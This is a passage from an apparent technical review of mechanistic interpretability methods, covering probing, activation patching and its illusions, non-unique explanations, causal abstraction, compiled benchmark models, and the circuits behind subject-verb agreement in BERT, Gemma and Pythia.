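Even a decisive knockout doesn't show what the verb token takes from the subject's position. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, answered this kind of question for an arithmetic task. Their transformer receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and must output the digit in that position when $N$ is written in base $B$. The answer is

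$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B .$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the formula gives 15. A model might follow the formula by computing $B^D$, dividing $N$ by it, rounding down and taking the remainder. Three ten-layer models, trained with different seeds, averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of $N$ and $B$ absent from training.

Linear probes seemed to confirm the staged calculation, but the quantities they decoded were already substantially decodable in untrained networks. At the token that contains $D$, which comes after $N$ and $B$ in the prompt, the probes predicted $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.25 and 0.50 for a linear model that used only the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$. For $N/B^D$, training never closed more than about a third of the gap that untrained networks left.

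Darade and Thorat then cut the links through which the output positions read the $D$ token. Accuracy fell to 32 per cent when they cut these links in all ten layers (numbered 0 to 9). It was 99.75 per cent when they cut them only in layers 4 to 9, 91 per cent for layers 2 to 9, and 35 per cent for layers 1 to 9. The output positions therefore depend mainly on what they read in the early layers, but the probes could already decode much of $N/B^D$ at that stage, so the timing alone doesn't show which quantity the output positions read.

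To find out, Darade and Thorat had the output positions read the $D$ token's keys and values from a different prompt, the donor, in every layer. They left the rest of the computation unchanged. If the output positions were reading $N/B^D$, a donor with a different $N$ or $B$ should change the answer.

| What differs in the donor | Original answer kept | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Only $N$ | 100% | 0% |
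| Only $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| Only $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions take $D$ from this token but apparently nothing about $N$ or $B$, although a probe can read $N/B^D$ from the token almost perfectly. A search for a small set of sufficient attention links gave results consistent with this. With about a fifth of the candidate links, the models still reached 93.4 per cent accuracy, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ passed to the output positions by mostly separate routes.

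Darade and Thorat's result concerns one route. They don't claim that the model never performs the staged calculation, and it might do so at the output positions, whose computation they did not analyse. For the route they tested, their result is much stronger evidence than removing a probe's direction would have been. The donor's keys and values come from a real prompt, and the test gave a clear positive result when $D$ changed, so it could have detected an effect of $N$ or $B$.

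The same design would work for agreement. In "by the dancers the singer", an experimenter could replace what the verb token reads at the subject's position with the vector from one of two donor phrases, "by the dancer the singer" or "by the dancers the singers". If the link carries only the subject's number, the first donor should leave the verb singular and the second should make it plural. In a two-layer model, the vector at "singer" may also contain the number of "dancers" by the time the second layer reads it. A probe would detect that number whether or not the verb token uses it.

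### When a patch creates its own effect

Replacing a whole vector doesn't show which direction within it encodes number, so researchers also patch single directions. To transfer the value along a unit vector $v$ from sentence A to sentence B, they compute

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v .$$

Even if the verb changes as expected, it doesn't follow that $v$ encodes the subject's number and that the model uses it, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed.

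Makelov and colleagues' smallest example is easy to restate for agreement. Suppose the hidden vector is $h = (s, 0, s)$, where $s$ is the subject's number, and the model chooses the plural verb when $2h_2 + h_3$ is positive. The third coordinate alone determines the choice, because the second is always zero. Makelov and colleagues call the second coordinate dormant, since changing it could still change the choice. They call the first causally disconnected, since it encodes number but has no effect on the choice.

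Patching along the direction $v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1, 0)$ from a plural sentence, $(1, 0, 1)$, into a singular one, $(-1, 0, -1)$, gives $(0, 1, -1)$. The output is then $2 - 1 = +1$, so the model switches to the plural verb. This happens because the patch takes the difference between the sentences in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output, and adds half of it to the second coordinate, which is normally zero.

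Removal can be misleading in the same way. Removing $v$ from the singular vector leaves $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1)$, for which the output is 0. To an experimenter who tried both interventions, $v$ would seem both sufficient and necessary, even though the unmodified model's choice of verb doesn't depend on it.

An ordinary probe is unlikely to find this particular direction, since a coordinate that never varies is no help in predicting number. The risk is greater with methods that train a direction to have the largest possible effect on the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is one of these, and Makelov and colleagues used it on GPT-2 Small with sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. They looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. A score of 0 means that the patch didn't change the model's preference between the names, and a score above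 100 means that the wrong name won on average:

| Place in the model | Trained direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside an MLP layer | 46.7 | 13.5 | −8 |
| Residual stream | 140.7 | 127.5 | 123.6 |

In the MLP layer, the direction loses most of its effect when the part that doesn't influence the layer's output is removed, and patching the whole vector has a slightly opposite effect. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 hidden values and reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no influence on what comes later. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Every update to a position goes through its residual stream, so information can't bypass a patch there as it can bypass an MLP layer.

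### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they consider such effects facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test can reject a correct explanation. In the three-coordinate example, they split the third coordinate's direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, into a part that the output ignores and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the remainder alone keeps only 20 per cent of the effect, although the input affects the output only through the third coordinate.

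The result depends on whether the experimenter rescales the remainder to unit length, as the patching formula requires. With rescaling, the genuine and misleading directions both keep 100 per cent of their effect, because both remainders point along the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy larger. Without rescaling, the genuine direction keeps 20 per cent and the misleading one 40 per cent. The test therefore can't distinguish them in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' general point.

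Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that the distinction is artificial in such a small example, because rotating the three coordinates turns the misleading direction into the one the model uses. They argue that this defence doesn't apply to a real transformer, where the rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A score near 50 can come from a tiny shift, such as a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a circuit often combines several contributions, so one component that consistently removes half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Both readings of the 46.7 score are reasonable, but the score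 of −8 for the whole vector is hard to explain if the MLP layer normally carries this information.

Later researchers have mostly adopted precautions without settling the argument. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches the residual stream and chooses subspaces because they are nearly independent of each other, rather than for their effect on the output. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests methods for detecting misleading interventions, using cases where the correct answer is known. It also cites Sutter and colleagues, who showed that any network can appear to implement any algorithm if the mapping between the network's vectors and the algorithm's variables is sufficiently flexible.

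*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares patches along trained directions with patches of the whole vector at the same place. It points out that even the direction Makelov and colleagues endorsed has a larger effect than the whole vector, 140.7 against 123.6. The difference is modest, but the whole-vector patch uses a state that the model produces, while the patch along the trained direction combines parts of two states.

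In a toy agreement model, an experimenter can, with little extra work, compare swapping the whole vector at the subject with swapping only its component along the direction that is supposed to encode number. Both swaps are between two sentences that differ only in "key" and "keys", and happen before the attention layer that reads the subject. If swapping the direction changes the verb about as often as swapping the whole vector, and swapping random directions doesn't, that is good evidence that the model uses number as encoded there. If swapping the direction has a much larger effect than swapping the whole vector, at least part of that effect is an artifact of the intervention.

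## Whether there is a single mechanism to find

Someone who describes "the mechanism" of an agreement model claims that certain components compute certain variables in a certain order, that these steps produce the choice of verb, and that no incompatible account does just as well. The last claim can fail in two ways. First, training runs with the same accuracy can end in different mechanisms. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports an agreement pilot in which one run in four carried part of the subject's number through the first layer. Second, a single trained model can fit several incompatible descriptions that all pass the usual tests.

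### Bracket models with the same answers and different attention

By 2023, researchers had seen attention heads in bracket models that work like a stack, attending to the most recent bracket still open, and had a mathematical construction that does the same. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked whether training normally produces such heads. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one part of a network, such as an attention pattern or a weight matrix, without considering the rest.

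Wen and colleagues' main proof concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. Under mild technical conditions, such a model can predict optimally on strings of any length only if each matched pair of brackets cancels out and has no effect on later predictions. They also construct models for which this condition is sufficient. The condition barely constrains the attention pattern, and even a head that attends equally to every position can satisfy it.

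A small example shows how. Let an opening bracket of type $t$ at depth $d$ contribute a vector $v_{t,d}$, and let its closing partner contribute $-v_{t,d}$. After the three brackets "([]", a head with uniform attention over $n$ tokens adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(v_{(,1} + v_{[,2} - v_{[,2}\right) = \frac{1}{n}\, v_{(,1} .$$

Only the open bracket is left, and the MLP can use it to predict ")". If several brackets are open, their vectors add up, and the MLP can pick out the deepest one as long as different depths use different coordinates.

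The same trick works for agreement. Suppose that the first layer of a model marks "dancers" in "by the dancers the singer" as part of a prepositional phrase, and that its MLP then sets the number value of marked nouns to 0. The second layer can then attend equally to all six tokens, including the verb token, because only "singer" has a nonzero number value. The signal is $-\tfrac16$, so the model correctly predicts "singular" even though its attention pattern shows no preference for the subject. Attention knockout would still reveal the dependence, since cutting the link to "singer" leaves a signal of 0.

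Wen and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently large transformer with random weights very probably contains an approximation of any given smaller transformer, which one can extract by setting some of the weights to zero. For any one matrix in the large network, there are therefore two ways to prune the network that make that matrix identical in both resulting models, even though the models compute different functions. Someone who inspected only that matrix couldn't tell the models apart. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how often training produces them.

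In their experiments, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97 per cent of the time, but most had no stack-like attention. To measure how much the attention patterns varied, the researchers compared 40 random initialisations on the same 16-bracket string and added up the squared differences between attention weights. The average was 2.20 for models with information about position and 2.27 for models without it. Completely random attention patterns would give 2.85. When the researchers fixed the first layer to output only bracket type and depth, which gave the second layer the same input every time, the average fell to 0.24.

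However, these models had not fully learned the language. They did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and their accuracy improved when Wen and colleagues added a training penalty that encouraged matched brackets to cancel out. Some of the variety may therefore reflect different imperfect solutions.

Later work also makes the stack-like head look less exceptional. Most of the 2026 bracket models described earlier have such a head, but they had to handle more bracket types and much longer strings. The difference may come from how many vectors the cancelling solution has to keep apart. It needs only eight in 50 dimensions for two types and four depths, which is easy, but 720 in 64 dimensions for 40 types and 18 depths. In the larger case, looking up the one relevant bracket may be easier to learn. Nobody has tested this explanation on the two sets of models.

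### The same representation with different arithmetic

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied modular addition, in which $8 + 6 = 2$ on a 12-hour clock. Nanda and colleagues had already found that one small transformer does this task by placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles. Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer network on addition modulo 59, a standard transformer and one with constant attention weights. Both placed the number $t$ at a point $E_t = (\cos wt, \sin wt)$ on each of several circles with different values of $w$.

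The standard transformer used the known method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get the angle of their sum. The network with constant attention had no easy way to multiply and used a method they call the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint of the two points:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

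The line from the centre through this midpoint depends only on $a+b$, so it identifies the answer. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on $a-b$. If the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre, where the lines for different answers are hard for the network to distinguish.

The score of the correct answer should therefore vary with $a-b$ in the Pizza method but not in the Clock method. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. In the standard transformer, the scores of correct answers hardly depended on $a-b$.

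A linear probe for the circle would succeed in both networks, so it would not show that they compute the answer differently. The same could happen with two agreement models that encode the subject's number along a single direction but find the subject in different ways. It helps to look, as Zhong and colleagues did, for cases where two candidate mechanisms predict different scores but the same answer.

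The two networks differ in architecture as well as in their random weights, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. But Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in initialisation and other settings can change the algorithm, and that networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm side by side. In their constant-attention network, one circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy and three together gave 91.4 per cent, because each circle compensates for the others' weaknesses.

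In 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues disputed the contrast between networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention, arguing that the two acquire geometrically equivalent representations and carry out the same algorithm. Whether two runs have "the same mechanism" thus depends partly on how detailed the description is.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

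Retraining doesn't help with the other problem, which arises within a single network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and count how many met the field's own criteria. Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. (For two nouns, XOR would say whether their numbers differ.)

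They followed two common research strategies. The first looks for a circuit and then interprets it. They tried every subset of the network's units and connections, running each as a network of its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates that fit the units' activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, 45,543 in total.

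The other strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that corresponded to their intermediate steps. They judged each match by its interchange-intervention accuracy. In a perfect match, replacing a step's value with its value from another input always changed the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

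As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match with an algorithm.

The largest of these figures overstate the disagreement because a circuit and the same circuit with one useless connection added count as two explanations, as do two locations of the same algorithm. But this doesn't explain why two different algorithms can pass the same causal test in one network. XOR is also an extreme case. It has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so two explanations have few chances to differ. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four. A toy language with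 varied templates may similarly allow fewer explanations than one with a single template, although they tested neither transformers nor language.

They discuss whether the lack of a unique explanation matters. Any explanation that helps predict or control a network may be good enough if that is the aim, and they read the dispute between Makelov and Wu as one about such aims. But the explanations conflict if the aim is to find out which computation the network performs. Preferring the simplest did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question why one extra unit should rule out an entirely different account. They suggest demanding more of an explanation instead, for example that it account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

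### When any algorithm fits

In larger networks, a variable rarely has its own unit. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers therefore first apply an alignment map, a reversible function $\phi$ that rewrites the vector $h$ in new coordinates. One or more of these coordinates should hold the variable. The researchers swap the values of those coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and run the rest of the network. Most use only linear functions for $\phi$, although the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, does not require this.

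Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any network can be aligned with almost any algorithm if the map between them doesn't have to be linear. The network and the algorithm must give the same outputs on the inputs in question. Two other important assumptions are input-injectivity, meaning that different inputs produce different internal vectors, and output-surjectivity, meaning that the internal vectors can produce every possible output. These two assumptions do little to limit the result because ordinary networks can easily satisfy them.

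A tiny agreement model shows what goes wrong. Suppose the vector at the verb token is $(s, a)$, where $s$ and $a$ are the grammatical numbers of the subject and the attractor, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and the model reads only the first coordinate. Someone proposes a more complicated algorithm that computes $m$, which is $+1$ if the two nouns match and $-1$ if they don't, and chooses the verb according to $m \times a$. This always gives the right verb, because $m \times a = s$. Now let $\phi$ flip the sign of the first coordinate whenever the second is negative, which turns $(s, a)$ into $(m, a)$.

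For example, "the keys to the cabinet" has the vector $(+1, -1)$, which the map turns into $(-1, -1)$ because the nouns don't match. We then replace $m$ with its value from "the keys to the cabinets", which is $+1$. The algorithm now predicts $+1 \times -1 = -1$, the singular verb. In the network, the new coordinates are $(+1, -1)$, the inverse map turns them into $(-1, -1)$, and the model chooses the singular verb. All the other swaps also succeed, so the proposed algorithm passes perfectly even though the map, not the network, checks whether the nouns match.

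A linear map could not do this, because the matching cases $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two. Allowing only linear maps rules out the false account here, but it would also rule out a true one if a network encoded a variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Pythia models, using a task of completing sentences about Mary, John and a drink. With sufficiently powerful maps, they reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy in randomly initialised models. They could also align the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map does provide some information, but they know of no principled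 way to trade it off against accuracy.

One response is to keep maps linear because that matches what researchers have found so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly. But it mentions small recurrent networks that encode sequences of symbols non-linearly, and toy models are closer to those networks than to Pythia. It also notes that neuroscientists disagree about whether arbitrary linear maps are too permissive or unnecessarily restrictive. Linearity is therefore a working assumption about a given network, which experimenters can partly check. If the same search for a map succeeds equally well in untrained copies of an agreement model, its success in the trained model is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

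### Three descriptions of one agreement model

Imagine an agreement model trained only on sentences that start with their subject, such as "the keys to the cabinet". Three researchers describe it as copying the subject's number, as attending to the first noun, and as attending to the noun without a preposition. In these sentences, all three phrases refer to the same noun. Here is what each description predicts in five tests:

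| Test | Copy the subject's number | Attend to the first noun | Attend to the noun without a preposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "keys" with "key" | Verb changes | Verb changes | Verb changes |
| Cut the verb token's link to "keys" | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy falls to chance |
| Hide "to" from "cabinet" in the first layer | No prediction | No effect | "Cabinet" competes with "keys" |
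| "by the dancers the singer" | Singular | Plural | Singular |
| "the toys that the boy" | Singular | Plural | No clear answer |

Researchers most often run the first two tests, which support all three descriptions equally. A more precise measurement of how much attention goes to "keys" wouldn't distinguish them either. (The predictions for the cut assume that the attractors' grammatical number is random and that there is no other route from the subject.)

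The third test separates two of the descriptions using only sentences from the training language. In the hand-built two-layer model, "cabinet" gets its mark from "to", and without the mark it draws as much attention as "keys". A model that attends to the first noun doesn't need the information from "to". A clear change in attention when "to" is hidden is more informative than no change, because the trained model may still recognise the phrase in another way, such as from the word after the preposition.

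The same two descriptions predict different behaviour on "By the dancers the singer", but such sentences are out of distribution for this model. A singular verb would support the preposition account, while errors might only mean that the model's way of detecting phrases doesn't work at the start of a sentence.

"Copy the subject's number" specifies what information reaches the verb but not how the model finds the subject, so the table has no prediction for it in the third row. On the training sentences it is compatible with either of the other two, so it is not quite a rival to them. Applied to all English sentences, it is a much stronger claim than either, and "the toys that the boy" would test it.

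Some descriptions differ only in wording, and no experiment can separate them. One researcher says that the head gives the subject a score of 6 and everything else 0, while another says that it leaves the subject at 0 and suppresses everything else to $-6$. With five other tokens, the subject's weight is

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 5} = \frac{e^0}{e^0 + 5e^{-6}} \approx 0.988$$

in both cases, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. "Seeks the subject" and "ignores the rest" are the same mechanism here. It would be a mistake to count them as evidence that the mechanism is ambiguous.

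### Checking every step

The table still tests one prediction at a time. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a standard for a complete description. They treat the description as a program with as many steps as the network has components. For each step they need a function $\alpha$, which reads the program's variables from the network's vectors, and a function $\gamma$, which turns the variables back into vectors. Four conditions, which they call axioms, must then hold for all but a small share $\epsilon$ of inputs:

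1. **Prefix equivalence.** If the program runs from the input up to any step, its variables match those that $\alpha$ reads from the network at the same point.
2. **Component equivalence.** Each single step, starting from the variables read from the network just before it, gives the variables read just after it.
3. **Prefix replaceability.** If the program replaces everything up to a given step, and $\gamma$ hands its result to the rest of the network, the final output stays the same.
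4. **Component replaceability.** The output also stays the same if the program replaces only a single step.

Testing each step separately is not enough because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong for 5 per cent of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong for up to half of them.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. The model receives a formula such as "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)" and determines whether any assignment of true and false satisfies it. Their formulas have ten such clauses and up to five variables, and the model was right 99.76 per cent of the time. They concluded that the first layer gathers the two halves of each clause at one position, that 34 MLP neurons in the second layer then test the formula against possible assignments, and that the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these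 neurons is sufficiently active.

They wrote two versions of what the neurons do. In the simple version, each neuron is active if the formula is true under at least one assignment from a list. The detailed version uses decision trees, which can also express that some assignments make a neuron less active. These are the error rates, given as upper confidence limits:

| Condition | Simple version | Decision trees |
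|---|---|---|
| The program predicts which of the 34 neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The model's output stays the same when the program replaces everything up to these neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple version is slightly better at predicting the network's output but clearly worse at predicting what happens inside it. Palumbo and colleagues object to interchange-intervention accuracy because it compares outputs after a swap without directly checking that the internal states match. Even the decision trees get at least one neuron wrong in almost a fifth of formulas, so neither version is a complete account at the level of individual neurons.

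The result also depends on which states count as equal. For the first layer, the error was almost zero when "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or $x_0$" counted as the same clause, and 84.9 per cent when they counted as different. Ignoring the order of the variables is reasonable because the second layer hardly responds to it. But such choices can make a description pass, so researchers should report them with the error rates.

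The preposition account of the agreement model has an intermediate variable that the axioms can test. After the first layer, $\alpha$ would read whether each noun has a mark, and $\gamma$ would write an idealised mark into the vectors before the second layer runs. "Copy the subject's number" has no intermediate variable. If a researcher treats the whole model as one component, this description passes whenever it predicts the right verb, so passing adds nothing to the behavioural test. A claim that a description meets the axioms therefore means little unless it includes the number of steps in the description. Palumbo and colleagues consider their conditions necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and two different programs could both meet them.

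### Building the mechanism in

Researchers can also choose the mechanism themselves, which avoids the question of which one training produced. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, compiles programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention and MLP layers can do. A researcher could write the steps of the hand-built two-layer agreement model as a RASP program, and Tracr would generate the weights.

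If a circuit-finding method then identifies a component that the program doesn't use, the result is wrong. Researchers could also use a compiled model to measure the problem that Méloux and colleagues found by counting how many false descriptions pass the same tests as the true one.

The weights of compiled models differ from those of trained models. Tracr gives each variable its own coordinates and leaves most weights at zero. A trained model may store several variables in overlapping directions, keep duplicate copies, or spread one step over several heads, so a method that works on a compiled model may fail on it.

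Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built InterpBench, a collection of test transformers trained by gradient descent to implement circuits specified in advance. During training, they swapped internal values between inputs and penalised the model if its output didn't change as the chosen algorithm predicts. They also penalised it if components outside the circuit affected the output. The resulting models have more realistic weights than Tracr's, and their circuits are still known.

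The added penalties still exclude solutions that ordinary training might reach, such as spreading the subject's number over two layers. A method's success on these models is good evidence that it can recover a mechanism someone put there, but we can't infer from it whether a transformer trained only to predict the verb would mark prepositional phrases, attend to the first noun or do something else.

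## How pretrained language models handle agreement

In a toy model, only the subject noun shows the subject's number (singular or plural), and there are few routes from it to the verb. A pretrained language model has many more layers and heads, and its training text contains many other words that reveal the subject's number. Researchers have still found a largely similar mechanism in these models, with a few attention heads moving the subject's number to the verb in a very simple code. They have also found additional routes, components that work against agreement, and circuits that keep changing long after the model has learned to choose the right verb.

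### Reversing the number code in BERT and Gemma

An early causal test used BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, hid the main verb in sentences like "The author that the teachers admire is happy" and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". They trained a linear probe for number on the vectors at the main subject, removed the direction it used, trained another probe on what was left, and so on. This gave them up to eight perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$, along which they changed each vector $h$ to

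$$h' = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} (h \cdot b_j)\, b_j .$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the directions. With $\alpha = 2$, it reflects the vector, so a coordinate of $+3$ becomes $-3$ and should encode the opposite grammatical number. The largest effects came from $\alpha = 5$ and eight directions. That setting turns $+3$ into $-12$, which gave BERT a greatly exaggerated signal for the opposite number.

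When Hao and Linzen changed the vectors at all positions in layer 8, BERT went from choosing the right verb 91.7 per cent of the time to choosing the wrong one 84.6 per cent of the time. This reversal is better evidence than a fall to chance, which could happen if BERT had merely lost the subject's number. The change also left BERT's predictions of words other than nouns and verbs intact, whereas the same change along eight random directions made them far worse. Twenty-five versions of BERT trained with different seeds gave similar results.

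Where BERT encoded the subject's number depended on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows the subject's number, and changing the vector at that position in any of layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" shows it too. In sentences of this kind, changing the vector at the subject, or at both the subject and "admires", had no effect. Hao and Linzen conclude that a redundant cue makes BERT distribute the subject's number over several positions. By the last layer, only the position of the hidden verb mattered.

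Gemma and Pythia models process text from left to right, like the toy models. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* used activation patching on Gemma 2B to find the heads that bring the subject's number to the last position before the verb. One head in layer 13 has by far the largest effect. A head in layer 17 helps, and another in the same layer pushes towards the wrong verb. The main head spreads its attention across the sentence instead of concentrating on the subject, perhaps because the middle layers have already passed information from the subject to the words between it and the verb. One neuron accounts for most of the contribution of the MLP that follows this head. Positive values of this neuron favour forms such as "are" and "were", and negative values favour "is" and "has".

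The same head was the most important in Spanish sentences. Adding the number direction found in English to the head's output made the model prefer plural Spanish verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the opposite. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B have similar heads, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the preference only for plural subjects.

### Measuring necessity and sufficiency in Pythia

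Both of these papers study models after training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows agreement during training in Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved along the way. The paper covers one run of Pythia-1b (16 layers with 8 heads each) and ten runs of Pythia-410m (24 layers with 16 heads each) with different random seeds.

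Yao and colleagues' main sentences follow one template, as in "The guard near the doctors", and come in pairs that differ only in the subject's number. Attractors are singular as often as they are plural. The team used 400 pairs to search for important components and another 192 to test those components.

Their measures start from the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of the probability of the right verb form divided by that of the wrong one. In the finished Pythia-1b the gap is 3.48, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1 for the right verb. Let $G_{\text{other}}$ be the gap on the other sentence of each pair, with the two verb forms in the same order, so that it is negative when the model is right. The two measures are

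$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}} .$$

The experimenter gets $G_{\text{avg}}$ by replacing a component's activations with their average over many sentences, and $G_{\text{swap}}$ by replacing them with the activations from the other sentence of the pair. A necessity of 100 per cent means the model has no preference left without the component's normal activity. A sufficiency of 100 per cent means swapping the component's activations has as much effect as swapping the subject noun itself. Necessity and sufficiency both measure the strength of a preference, so a component with 50 per cent necessity need not be responsible for half of the correct answers.

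### Early learning and the errors that remain

Pythia models train for 143,000 steps. Yao and colleagues found that, up to step 512, every model got less than 2 per cent of the pairs right, where a pair counts only if the model chooses the right verb in both sentences. By step 2,000, less than 2 per cent of the way through training, median accuracy was 96.9 per cent for the ten Pythia-410m models and 99.0 per cent for Pythia-1b.

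Accuracy fell slightly with further training, ending at 91.7 and 94.8 per cent. Pythia-1b got ten of 192 pairs wrong at the end, up from two, and these errors involved attractors whose number differs from the subject's. Yao and colleagues call the decline somewhat mysterious.

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, show how such errors develop. They tested ten seeds of each Pythia model from 14 to 410 million parameters and kept separate scores for each combination of subject and attractor number. For "is" and "are", they describe three phases:

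1. The models nearly always prefer "is", the more frequent form, whatever the subject.
2. They become sensitive to the noun just before the verb. Accuracy rises sharply for plural subjects with no attractor or a plural one, but falls for singular subjects with a plural attractor.
3. Accuracy improves in all conditions until the end of training.

For other verbs, the models initially prefer the plural form, because forms like "admire" are more common in the training text than forms like "admires". The phases come later for verbs whose singular form consists of two tokens. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that models first learn how frequent each token is, then which token tends to follow which, and then longer patterns. They call their analysis exploratory and did not look inside the models.

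In the second phase, the models behave much like AGREE-RECENT. The pairwise scoring used for Pythia-1b would miss this phase. Both sentences of a pair have the same attractor, so a model that always agrees with the nearest noun gives the same answer to both and gets no pairs right, just like a model that always answers "is". Average accuracy is not much better at detecting this phase, because gains in some conditions offset losses in others.

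### A circuit that changes while behaviour stays stable

To find important MLP neurons, Yao and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by an estimate of how strongly the agreement gap depends on it. They then checked the highest-ranked neurons by intervening on them. At each stage of training, they estimated how many neurons at the subject noun it takes to reach at least 50 per cent necessity and 50 per cent sufficiency. They also tested every attention head at the position before the verb and scored it by the lower of the two measures. These are the results for Pythia-1b, with the median number of neurons for the eight Pythia-410m seeds whose training went smoothly:

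| Training step | Neurons, Pythia-410m | Neurons, Pythia-1b | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 472.5 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 153.5 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 51 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 19.5 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 15.5 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 14 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

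Most of the circuit's shrinking happens before step 18,000, well after the models have learned to choose the right verb. Pythia-1b and two of the eight seeds need more neurons at the end of training than at step 18,000. The smaller sets of neurons are mostly contained in the larger ones, which suggests that the circuit loses neurons more than it replaces them. For example, all 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000.

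The other two seeds had sudden jumps in training loss, and their circuits changed abruptly. One circuit grew from 35 neurons at step 50,000 to 255 at the end of training, and only one of the original 35 remained.

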